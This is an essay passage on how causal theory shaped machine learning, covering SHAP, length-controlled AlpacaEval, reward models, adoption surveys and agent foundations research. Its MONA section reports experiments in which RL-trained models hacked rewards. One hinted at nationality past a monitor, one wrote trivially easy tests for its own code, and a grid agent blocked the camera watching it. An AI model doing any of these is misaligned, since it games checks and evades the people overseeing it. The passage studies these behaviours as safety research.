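The causal argument had a clearer effect on software that explains individual predictions. SHAP, a Python library that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the credit for a prediction among a model's features. It uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

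While only some of the features have been added, the method must fill in the others somehow. Let S be the set of features added so far, x_S their values for the person in question, and f the model. There are two main choices:

conditioning: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

intervening: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditioning draws the missing features from people who share the values x_S. Intervening draws them from everyone.

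A case from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows the difference. Suppose a lending model returns 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and ignores everything else. The bank's file also records whether the applicant lives in a rich neighbourhood. Half the applicants have a high income, and exactly those people live in rich neighbourhoods. For an applicant with both, the expected prediction is:

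| Features added | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditioning, neighbourhood adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Income also gets 0.25. With intervening, income gets the whole 0.5 and neighbourhood gets 0. The conditioning values would mislead an engineer who wanted to know what the model uses.

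Janzing and colleagues derive the second answer from Pearl's theory. They separate the applicant's real characteristics from the numbers that someone types into the program. Those numbers are the causes of the output, whatever causes what in the world outside. Setting some of them leaves the rest with their usual joint distribution, so

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where Y is the program's output. They justify this kind of formula with the back-door criterion, and the only causal knowledge it requires is that inputs determine outputs.

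### How the argument entered the code

The 2017 paper defined SHAP values using conditional expectations. Because these were hard to compute, part of the software assumed that the features were independent and drew values for the missing ones from the whole population. Janzing and colleagues pointed out that this approximation was itself the right quantity, and warned against "improving" it. Causal theory changed the justification for that part of SHAP but not the values it computed.

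SHAP's code for models built from decision trees also changed. Janzing and colleagues report in a footnote that this tool, TreeExplainer, "has meanwhile been changed accordingly". In a GitHub thread, *TreeSHAP is not exact*, SHAP's developer explained that the library now broke the dependence between features by default "because of arguments based on causal inference", and linked to their paper. SHAP still has an option called "interventional", which according to the current documentation handles dependent features by the rules of causal inference, with a citation to the same paper. Since version 0.47 the default has been "auto", which chooses this option if the user supplies background data and otherwise follows the paths of the training examples through the trees.

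Few cases of causal theory influencing machine learning are this well documented. A widely used program has an option named after a causal concept, its documentation cites the causal argument, and switching the option can change the output. Pearl's theory supplied a reason to prefer one existing formula to another. Jerome Friedman had used the preferred formula in 2001 to plot how predictions depend on a feature, and Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that all their ideas were at least implicit in 2016 work by Anupam Datta and colleagues.

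Their numerical tests add little to that reason. They compared both kinds of Shapley value with a "true" attribution for linear models, defined as each feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. The interventional values equal this quantity apart from sampling error, so they were bound to match it more closely.

Many statisticians still prefer conditioning, because intervening can feed the model impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Kjersti Aas and colleagues, who work on risk management, think intervening gives implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. *shapr* (2025) describes a rival to the SHAP package that computes the conditional version. SHAP's developer concedes that impossible inputs are a problem but sees no way to avoid them, because if two inputs always match, only an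 unnatural input can reveal which one the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between the two methods depends on the application.

The name "interventional" can also mislead readers into thinking that SHAP's option estimates the effects of real-world changes. A rejected applicant may want to know how a better job would change the decision, and a better job would also change her income and perhaps her neighbourhood. SHAP's option leaves out those effects because it holds income and neighbourhood fixed at values drawn from other people. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the do-calculus to include them, but this requires a causal graph of how the applicant's features affect one another, which Janzing and colleagues had avoided needing.

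### Comparing chatbots at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model. The score is the chatbot's average chance of winning. In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. Its judgments favored long answers so strongly that GPT-4 Turbo's score against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% when prompted to be concise to 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

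Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic[ θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γ ]

Here θ measures the chatbot's quality relative to the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length, and s is its standard deviation. The last term allows for the difficulty γ of each instruction. The tanh makes extra length matter less and less. Deleting the length term and averaging the predictions over the instructions gives the corrected score.

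Suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.5 + 0.76), or about 56%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.5), or 38%.

The table compares this correction with simpler ones. Agreement is the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Sensitivity is the relative spread of a chatbot's scores when it is told to be concise, to be detailed, or neither.

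| Score | Agreement with human rankings | Sensitivity to requested length |
|---|---|---|
| Original win rate | 0.94 | 26% |
| Regression with the length term removed | 0.98 | 10% |
| Win rate divided by a function of average length | 0.96 | 15% |
| Average of the win rates on longer and on shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% |

The correction changed some chatbots' rankings substantially. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, rose 20 places. The gain in agreement is uncertain because it is based on only 38 chatbots and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

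Dubois and colleagues say they took the idea from methods for estimating a controlled direct effect, the effect of a treatment with an intermediate variable held fixed. In their causal graph, the choice of chatbot affects the verdict both directly and through length. They cite the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for the method, and Pearl for the point that including instruction difficulty can make the estimates more precise. They call length a mediator in some places and a confounder in others, although the two generally need different treatment. The calculation is an ordinary regression that a statistician could have written without a graph, but the causal framing contributed a precise question and, with it, a score that can still be interpreted as a win rate.

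Causal inference also supplied an objection to AlpacaEval's length correction. Estimating the effect of length requires positivity, which here means seeing both long and short answers from each chatbot. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval never checks this. If a chatbot always writes at length, the performance of its short answers has to be extrapolated. Dubois and colleagues found a related weakness when they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. The original win rate was only 3.7%, but the length-corrected score was 25.9%. Adding a penalty on the length coefficient φ reduced the corrected score to 12.2%.

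The length-controlled score became a standard measure, but the field has largely moved on. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* places AlpacaEval among the canonical tests of an earlier phase, before evaluators turned to testing agents in simulated environments. The software directory beam marks the code as stale in its entry *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, with no changes for about a year. Researchers training smaller models still report the score, and Wizwand's *Instruction Following Evaluation on AlpacaEval 2.0 (test)* lists results from as late as February 2026.

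### Reward models that ignore length

A preference for length does more harm in training than in a benchmark. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to get high rewards from that model. If the reward model has learned to favor longer answers, the chatbot learns to pad its answers.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) treats response length as a spurious cause of the reward and trains the reward model with a penalty that discourages dependence on length. It compares chatbots trained using two versions of this penalty with chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model plus a direct deduction for length. The deduction is a sensible baseline because it addresses the same problem without causal theory. Both versions of the penalty gave better performance than the deduction across a range of settings.

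*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into a causal part, which should determine the reward, and a non-causal part for features such as length. On mathematics problems, the model's rewards varied substantially less with answer length than those of strong competitors. They were also less sensitive to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user.

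Others had reached a similar design without the causal language. According to Dubois and colleagues, Wei Shen and colleagues (2023) and Lichang Chen and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to predict length alongside quality so that they could separate the two. A convincing test of the causal versions would compare them with these methods, using the same data and amount of tuning.

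## Citation counts and practitioner surveys

The cases in the previous sections are a selection, mostly from papers whose authors had a result to report. Counts of citations, papers and software users might correct for this because they cover a whole field, as might surveys, which gather answers directly from practitioners. However, most of these figures measure only mention, the lowest grade of influence, and they rarely separate Pearl's theory from the rest of causal inference.

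### What a citation count includes

In *Causal Inference (CI)*, a review of 2022, Pearl (2023) reported that articles on causal inference received a record of more than 10,200 citations that year. He linked the figure to a Google Scholar profile, which lists one person's publications, so it is presumably the total for his own work, including his work on Bayesian networks.

Rankless' *Judea Pearl*, a page based on the OpenAlex database, put Pearl's total at 78,300 citations in May 2026. It lists 127 of his papers under the topic "Bayesian Modeling and Causal Inference", but this report would need to count Bayesian modeling and causal inference separately.

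Citations are also a rough guide to lasting influence in general. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) took 72 papers that had won test-of-time awards at leading AI conferences and matched each with ten random papers from the same conference and year. The correlation between citations and winning an award was about 0.49. It was 0.64 for CausalCite, a score that compares papers that build on a work with similar papers that don't. Award committees can look up citation counts, so 0.49 probably overstates how well citations measure lasting influence.

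### The share of conference papers

In *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019), Gentzel, Garant and Jensen searched five conferences and a series of workshops for titles containing "cause", "causal" or "causality". They kept the papers about algorithms for causal modelling, and found 9 from 2014 and 41 from 2018. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the number rose from 3 to 13. NeurIPS also grew from about 410 accepted papers to about 1,010 in those years, so the causal share rose only from roughly 0.7% to 1.3%.

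Another large conference, ICLR, publishes its rejected submissions as well. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, sorted all 24,445 submissions from 2017 to 2024 by the keywords their authors supplied. The table shows some of the 45 classes.

| Class | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1,266 |
| Adversarial examples and training | 870 |
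| Generative adversarial networks | 380 |
| Out-of-distribution data | 275 |
| Causality | 202 |
| Explainability | 194 |
| Interpretability | 177 |
| Fairness | 133 |

Causality accounts for 0.8% of all submissions and 1.5% of those with a keyword common enough to place them in a class. Nearly half of the submissions had no such keyword. González-Márquez and Kobak assigned papers to the rarer keywords first, which makes small classes larger at the expense of large ones.

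By this measure, causality was a minor topic, about as large as explainability. But the size of a class is weak evidence of its influence. Generative adversarial networks, an earlier way of producing artificial images, had almost twice as many papers, although they had already gone out of fashion by 2024.

More recent figures are weaker. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, by a forum user called root, lists the ten largest subject areas among 19,658 submissions to the 2026 conference. Causal reasoning was not one of them, so it had at most 462 papers, or 2.35%. Authors choose only one primary area per paper, so someone writing about causal fairness may well choose fairness.

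ICLR gives causal reasoning its own subject area, while NeurIPS lists causal inference as an example of a probabilistic method, alongside variational inference and Gaussian processes. Pearl would be unlikely to classify it that way, since he has argued for decades that the language of probability cannot express an intervention.

The growing number of papers has not brought much more testing against real interventions. In the survey by Gentzel and colleagues, 61 papers used data from real systems, and 6 of them (10%) compared an algorithm's output with the measured effect of an intervention. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) reviewed 167 causal discovery papers from major conferences between 2019 and 2024. Among studies with real data, 7.5% made such a comparison. Of the studies whose data included interventions, 89% did not use the interventions to score the algorithms. The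 two reviews selected their papers differently, so the lower figure in the second is weak evidence of a decline, but in both, few papers showed readers whether the methods predict the effects of real interventions.

### Citing a method and running it

Finding out how many citations reflect use requires reading the citing papers. In *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?*, Rehill (2024) did this for causal forests, which estimate how an effect varies from person to person.

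Rehill searched two bibliographic databases for the term "causal forest" and found 197 articles, of which 85 applied the method to a substantive question. Rehill then went through the other articles that cite Wager and Athey's 2018 paper on the method and found only 48 more applications. The great majority of the citing articles removed in the first screening either mentioned causal forests without using them or cited the paper in a general remark about machine learning and causal inference.

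Causal forests come from the potential-outcomes tradition, so none of the 133 applications is evidence that causal graphs shaped practice. Researchers analyzed experiments in 54 of the applications and adjusted for measured covariates in 72, an approach that requires ignorability. Many of the 72 seem to have assumed ignorability without checking whether it was plausible. Only 23 papers reported a check that the treated and untreated groups overlapped, and 18 reported a test with a placebo treatment or an outcome that should not have changed. Rehill found no use of the wider range of refutation tests that DoWhy's developers recommend.

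The relative popularity of software differs on GitHub and in the papers. In April 2024, EconML, a Python library, had 3,817 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. The R package grf, by the inventors of causal forests, had 968. But 69 of the 133 papers named grf as their software, and only one named EconML. Rehill treats stars as a rough proxy for interest in industry, where Python is common, while academics mostly work in R. CausalML had the most stars of any library for estimating individual effects, but scikit-learn, the standard Python library for ordinary machine learning, had more than 50,000.

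Download counts for causal inference packages would be weak evidence of use, since automated systems repeatedly reinstall the same package. EconML, CausalML and grf can all estimate effects without a causal graph, so even a reliable count of their users would mainly measure the success of econometrics and uplift modelling.

### Prizes

Pearl's review of 2022 also lists three prizes as signs of a "major upsurge" in the status of causal inference. The Nobel Prize in economics went to David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens for their work on natural experiments. The Rousseeuw Prize for Statistics went to James Robins and four colleagues for causal inference in medicine and public health. Pearl himself received the BBVA Frontiers of Knowledge Award for "laying the foundations of modern AI".

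The Nobel Prize is poor evidence for the graphical theory because it rewarded a tradition that had not used Pearl's tools. Pearl himself complains in the same review that Imbens's Nobel lecture treats causal inference as a creation of computer science with no relevance to credible econometrics, and that frameworks without graphs still dominate causal analysis in economics.

The BBVA Foundation, which gave Pearl an award for his work, names applications in clinical trials, psychology, robotics and biology, most of them outside machine learning. One of his nominators was Vinton Cerf, a vice president at Google. Such prizes are good evidence that distinguished people value a theory, but a committee can reasonably award one without asking whether engineers use the theory's algorithms.

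### The survey of spring 2020

In spring 2020, Paul Hünermund, Jermain Kaminski and Carla Schmitt asked data scientists in industry about causal methods. Schmitt's *Causal Data Science in Practice* (2021) gives the main results.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Causal inference will become more important for decisions based on data | 83% |
| They run experiments to find causes and effects | 64% |
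| Observational methods require many assumptions about the data | 51% |
| Causal inference is already important in their projects | 44% |
| Experiments are not possible at all in their domain | 40% |
| Existing software is suitable for their purposes | 27% |

Schmitt calls the survey global but does not say how many people answered or how the team recruited them. People who already care about causal inference are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Suppose the team had invited 1,000 data scientists, of whom 200 considered causal inference important. If 15% of those 200 had replied but only 5% of the others, the team would have received 30 replies from the first group and 40 from the second. It would then have reported that 43% of data scientists considered causal inference important, when the true figure was 20%.

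The software that respondents knew suggests that they were more familiar with causal inference than typical data scientists. The most prominent libraries were DAGitty, CausalImpact and causaleffect in R, and CausalML and DoWhy in Python. DAGitty finds adjustment sets in a causal graph, and causaleffect runs the identification algorithm that Shpitser and Pearl published in 2006. A typical group of data scientists in 2020 would probably not have heard of causaleffect.

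So the survey reached some people who knew the graphical theory well, but it cannot show how many of them used it. Schmitt counts A/B tests as causal inference. He mentions directed acyclic graphs only as one of several observational methods, with matching and difference-in-differences, and gives no separate figure for them. A respondent who had never drawn such a graph could truthfully have given every answer in the table. The answers also raise doubts about what respondents meant by "causal inference". If the percentages refer to the same people, at least a fifth of them ran experiments to find causes and effects without calling causal inference important in their projects.

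No comparable survey seems to have followed, so it is unclear whether the 83% were right. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Machine Learning Approach Answers What-If Questions*, written in mid-2024 or later, still describes causal machine learning as "an emerging area" and explains it to managers by comparing it with A/B tests.

### Why adoption has been slow

Practitioners mostly blame a lack of skills and time. A majority in the 2020 survey said their organization was short of people who could do causal inference, and 42% said it planned to train existing staff. *Causal Inference is More than Fitting the Data Well* (Hünermund, 2021) adds that many teams have to get models into production too quickly for an elaborate study.

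He also points to a problem that training would not solve. A team that predicts sales can compare two models on held-back data and keep the better one, but a team that estimates the effect of a price rise usually cannot, because the quality of its estimate depends on assumptions that the data cannot check. Poinsot and colleagues argue that weak evaluation makes this worse. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes a "familiar disconnect" between theory and applications in every area of causal inference it discusses, and calls for more accessible methods.

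Joshua Loftus, who helped devise counterfactual fairness, thinks the problem lies in the standards used to judge causal models. In *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, Loftus (2024) begins by noting that every causal model has an equivalent predictive model, obtained by ignoring the direction of its arrows. The causal version assumes more, so it can be wrong in more ways. If an experimenter changes X and Y stays the same, the result refutes the claim that X causes Y but not a model that only predicts Y from X.

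Loftus considers this vulnerability a scientific virtue that researchers have learned to avoid. Referees who insist on correct models can attack each additional assumption, so a cautious author publishes the predictive model and lets readers draw the causal conclusion. Authors appear to draw it too. Loftus cites an analysis of about 38,000 observational studies in medicine, of which about 32% used directly causal language, and most of those did so only in their concluding sections.

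Loftus argues that a second pressure works against causal models in machine learning. Computer scientists prefer general-purpose algorithms with few assumptions, and companies prefer products that run without an expert for each customer. A causal model often needs someone who knows the subject to decide which variables cause which. The field also measures progress through competitions on fixed tasks, usually predictive ones, where any constraint on the model is likely to reduce accuracy.

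Loftus says there is no evidence to cite for this part of the argument, and labels as speculation the further suggestion that competitive conferences encourage referees to pick on causal assumptions. The ICLR data allow a rough check. González-Márquez and Kobak mapped acceptance decisions and review scores across the field and saw no systematic differences between topics. They did not test causality separately, and researchers who expect hostile referees may submit elsewhere, but the result does not support the idea that referees at this conference were especially hard on causal papers.

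The preference for predictive benchmarks also cannot explain the worst results for causal methods. DomainBed and the tables of Nastl and Hardt tested accuracy in new domains, which advocates of invariance had promised to improve, and CausalBench applied a fully causal standard. In these cases, practitioners who kept using ordinary methods lost nothing.

A company may also not need better causal estimates to decide what to do. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, describe causal decision making at scale as a routine part of business and argue that good decisions do not require accurate estimates of effects. Suppose a shop sends a coupon whenever it expects to gain money. If the true gain from one customer is $4 and confounding inflates the estimate to $12, the shop is still right to send the coupon. If the true gain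 is $0.50 and the estimate is −$0.50, the shop wrongly withholds the coupon, even though the error is far smaller. A company can also compare two targeting rules in an A/B test and keep the more profitable one without learning the individual effects. Rehill argues that causal forests suit researchers better than firms partly because firms can run such tests.

Lack of skill does not explain why the teams that knew the theory best chose other methods, though it is a plausible explanation for the average data science team. The researchers who decided against the do-calculus at Bing and explicit SCMs at Amazon had the training and software to use them, and strong professional reasons to prefer them.

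The skills explanation is becoming easier to test, because GPT-6 Astra's results on CausalDS suggest that language models can now supply much of the missing expertise. If analysts avoided causal graphs mainly because they didn't understand identification, those with such an assistant should start drawing them. However, the first version of Netflix's agent relied on an estimator that doesn't require a causal graph.

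## What the case implies for forecasting alignment theory

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Some researchers approach it through agent foundations, the mathematical study of agency, decisions and goals. This work is meant to eventually guide the building of safe AI, but it does not start from any particular system, and most of its results are theorems about idealized agents. Anyone deciding whether to fund or join the field has to guess whether those theorems will ever matter to engineers, and its supporters have cited causality as one precedent.

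### From philosophy to engineering

Luke Muehlhauser used causal inference as an example in a 2013 blog post, "From Philosophy to Math to Engineering", when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of the early work on agent foundations. He wrote that philosophers had wondered for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what, and that some thought it impossible without experiments. In the 1990s Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from existing data, and engineers then wrote software that does so. Muehlhauser thought the sub-problems of safe AI were at different stages of the same progression, with some still philosophy and others already mathematics.

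Muehlhauser's history is accurate in what it covers, but the software he had in mind does causal discovery, which has one of the theory's weaker records on real data. His account also treats the engineering stage as complete once somebody has written a program. A precedent for AI safety needs more than that, because in AI safety the program has to work and the people building AI have to use it.

### Momentum or fitness

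The best-known dispute about agent foundations concerns an earlier stage, whether there is a good theory of agency to find. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* credits the debate's name to the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. In September 2018, Ngo described a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness", though he suspected that it was like fitness. Physicists define momentum with an exact equation and prove things about it. An organism's evolutionary fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings, so biologists use the concept constantly without a simple formula for it.

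Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on. A programmer writing a search engine can ignore the logic gates at the bottom of the machine, because gates do exactly what their description says. *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs his case against MIRI's research from three premises:

- It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
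- Real advanced AI systems are two or more levels above the mathematics of agency.
- That mathematics will always be imprecise.

The page's author guesses that Abram Demski of MIRI would deny that the mathematics has to stay imprecise, while his colleagues Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky would deny that imprecise theories are so hard to build on. MIRI's stated hopes were also more modest than some critics assumed. For instance, it expected a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning to make the first advanced systems easier to understand in a general way, which would be what Weiss called enlightenment.

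Causal theory is a useful test of this debate because it turned out like momentum, with exact definitions and complete rules. It still made a poor foundation for much of machine learning because the errors were in the causal graphs. The do-calculus is sound, but it cannot correct a wrong arrow in the graph it is given. So even if Ngo's original suspicion was wrong and an exact theory of agency exists, Shah's doubt could survive in another form, because the theory might be precise only about models that don't fit the systems people build.

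Ngo has since become an optimist. In *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the field, he writes that he is excited about agent foundations as a way to align AI otherwise built from ordinary neural networks. He thinks MIRI and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, both saw understanding intelligence as useful mainly for building safe AI from scratch. If Ngo is right, a theory of agency could be useful even if no one builds a machine according to it.

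### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument from causality runs:

1. Causality was an unclear notion, and researchers made it exact.
2. The exact notion proved useful.
3. Agency and goals are unclear in a similar way.
4. Therefore an exact theory of agency and goals will prove useful.

Researchers did make causality exact. Before the back-door criterion, an analyst had no general procedure for determining whether adjusting for a variable would remove bias or add it. Graphs and potential outcomes, which different people developed for different purposes, also give the same answers where both apply. This is encouraging because it suggests the definitions describe something real. But practitioners were already using randomized experiments decades before graphs.

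Bing's advertising team used a causal graph to narrow its uncertainty, and interpretability researchers took the definitions behind activation patching from mediation analysis. An optimist can fairly call these successes. But people recommend agent foundations for one particular problem, so the argument depends on whether causal models helped with the problem they were recommended for. Pearl's advocates recommended them for coping with new environments, where ordinary training matched or beat the causal methods in the main independent tests.

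Those who are optimistic that agency resembles causality have a respectable historical argument. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* observes that science began in pockets where the world is simple, such as the motion of the planets, or where people had made it simple, as with low-friction planes. Knowledge spread from there, and the world proved more knowable than it had seemed. Richens and Everitt's theorem, that a sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned a causal model, may be one such pocket. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares his field to computer science, where a theorist who grasped the idea of a computing machine could work out much of the theory without further experiments.

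An anonymous commenter on Altair's post doubts that computation is a typical case, because it may be unusual in how neatly it can be formalized. People are well described as agents in some respects and badly in others, and the commenter wants a theory of agency that can distinguish the two. If the theory doesn't help us understand humans or current AI models, why expect it to apply to the first powerful systems? I find no good answer to this in the thread.

 

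Causal theorists could at least test their definitions on cases like the kidney stones, where people accept the answer once they see it, but there are no agreed cases for testing definitions of agency.

The final step infers a rule from one success. The anonymous commenter objects that people remember the mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Another commenter, aysja, replies that most experiments also come to nothing, and that a few successes, such as Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, can make up for many failures. The anonymous commenter answers that such theories survived because scientists went on to check them against experiments. The causal record supports that answer. It took DomainBed to show that invariance penalties added little on natural images, and tests on rescaled data to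 show that NOTEARS had been relying on the scale of the variables.

### Incentives as paths in a graph

Causal influence diagrams are a closer precedent than causal inference in general, because they apply structural causal models to alignment itself. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them instead to predict what a trained system will try to do.

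A causal influence diagram is a causal graph whose nodes are decisions, utilities (the rewards the system maximizes) or other variables. In the underlying model, every variable except the decision has an equation. Training supplies the missing equation, called the policy, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model (SCM).

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) asks which variables an agent has an incentive to control and which it has an incentive to respond to. An earlier definition had counted anything the agent would benefit from manipulating, including things it had no way to affect. The newer one is stricter. Let D be the decision, U the total utility and X some other variable. Write U(X_d) for the utility if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while D itself stayed as it was. There is an instrumental control incentive on X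 if, for some d and given what the agent observes,

E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

under every optimal policy. In words, the decision affects the reward by way of X. Everitt and colleagues note that this is Pearl's natural indirect effect, the quantity that Vig and colleagues measured for neurons in GPT-2.

Their main example is a system that recommends a series of posts and earns a reward for clicks. Suppose inflammatory posts polarize the user, with these invented click rates:

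| Posts | User's opinions | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Original | 40% |
| Inflammatory | Original | 30% |
| Inflammatory | Polarized | 60% |

The best policy is to show inflammatory posts, which score 60%. The same posts would have scored 30% if the user had held the opinions that calm posts would have produced. Because the two figures differ, the system has an incentive to control the user's opinions.

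A designer can find this out without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Here the path is posts → opinions → clicks. To remove the incentive, they suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. That model predicts a 40% click rate for calm posts and 30% for inflammatory ones, so the system shows the calm ones. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked with their original preferences, and training it on posts shown individually might achieve this.

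Response incentives connect this work to fairness. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when the system has a response incentive on the protected attribute. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and race influences which school they attended. The predictor therefore has a response incentive on race, which disappears if the university removes the school from the inputs.

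The method shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and it needs a correct graph. Everitt and colleagues point out that this requirement is easier to meet here than elsewhere, because designers choose the system's inputs and objective and so know many of the arrows. The theorems also concern optimal policies, and a trained network may not be optimal. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive and proposes to install incentives in a running agent and measure whether its behaviour changes.

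Researchers have applied the diagrams widely in papers. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists applications to reward tampering, in which a system modifies its own reward function, and to defining honesty, deception and manipulation. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses the diagrams in prompts for language-model agents.

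### From a diagram to a training method

The clearest case of a training method with roots in this work is MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, developed it to prevent reward hacking, which is getting a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. They focused on multi-step hacks, since an early step can undermine the checks on a later one.

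At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes

rᵢ + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA instead maximizes

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. In the causal influence diagram, this deletes the paths from the current action to future rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step. It does keep an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

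The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA, using identical feedback for both. In one test, a language model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve it. In the made-up data, the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model was rewarded for cheating. Under ordinary training, it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and a monitor failed to notice. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced this model's performance but not that of the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

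In another experiment, the model wrote its own test cases before writing code. With ordinary training it wrote trivially easy tests and bad programs, whereas with MONA it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated a third experiment, in which an agent on a grid can block the camera that watches it. The agent hacked its reward 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

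MONA's protection against reward hacking depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model would complete the task, reward hacking came back. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* examines how far approval can depend on outcomes before MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

It is unclear how much credit causal theory deserves for this, though the lineage is documented. Farquhar and colleagues describe the content-recommendation redesign as a special case of MONA, and they trace a similar 2020 proposal, decoupled approval, to incentive analysis with these diagrams. But the training program doesn't use a diagram, and the proof is short. Christiano had also suggested in 2014 that agents should act on an overseer's approval, years before anyone drew the diagrams. The experiments show the value of a short horizon, which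 an engineer could have tried without the theorem.

MONA doesn't seem to have been used to train any publicly known production system either. Farquhar and colleagues call it "probably unnecessary" for current systems and recommend better monitoring for now.

### Two theories with other histories

Causality is one case, and other formal theories reached practice at very different speeds. Differential privacy was fast. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 to make precise the idea that a published statistic should reveal almost nothing about any one person. A randomized program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of outputs,

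P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

In a survey technique from 1965, each person asked an embarrassing question secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves much, but if 40% of people say "yes", the share whose true answer is yes is about 30%.

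The US Census Bureau used differential privacy in a public map of commuting patterns in 2008, Google used it in the Chrome browser in 2014, and the Bureau applied it to the 2020 census. Adoption was fast partly because the guarantee rests on noise that the engineers add themselves, rather than on an assumption about the world that might not hold. The Bureau also had a legal duty of confidentiality, which gave it a reason to want a proof.

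Statistical learning theory took longer, and its usefulness later declined. It asks when a rule that fits the training data will also work on new data. In its simplest form, if a learner chooses from a finite set H of rules using n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 1,000 rules, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is below one percentage point. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the more general theory, which covers infinite sets of rules, in 1971. In 1992 Vapnik and two colleagues introduced the support vector machine, whose design drew on that theory. By the end of the decade it was a leading method for sorting documents.

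Neural networks then became the dominant method. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the same formula gives an upper limit on error of about 1,360%, which is meaningless because error cannot exceed 100%. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image networks could memorize random labels, so a count of what a network could represent does not explain why it works on new images. The theorem is still true, but it is of almost no use to an engineer building such a network.

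| Result | Early use | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, 2006 | Census map, 2008 | 2 |
| Differential privacy, 2006 | Chrome, 2014 | 8 |
| Causal graphs and do-calculus, 1995 | Bing's reserve experiments, 2012 | 17 |
| Direct and indirect effects, 2001 | Mediation analysis of GPT-2, 2020 | 19 |
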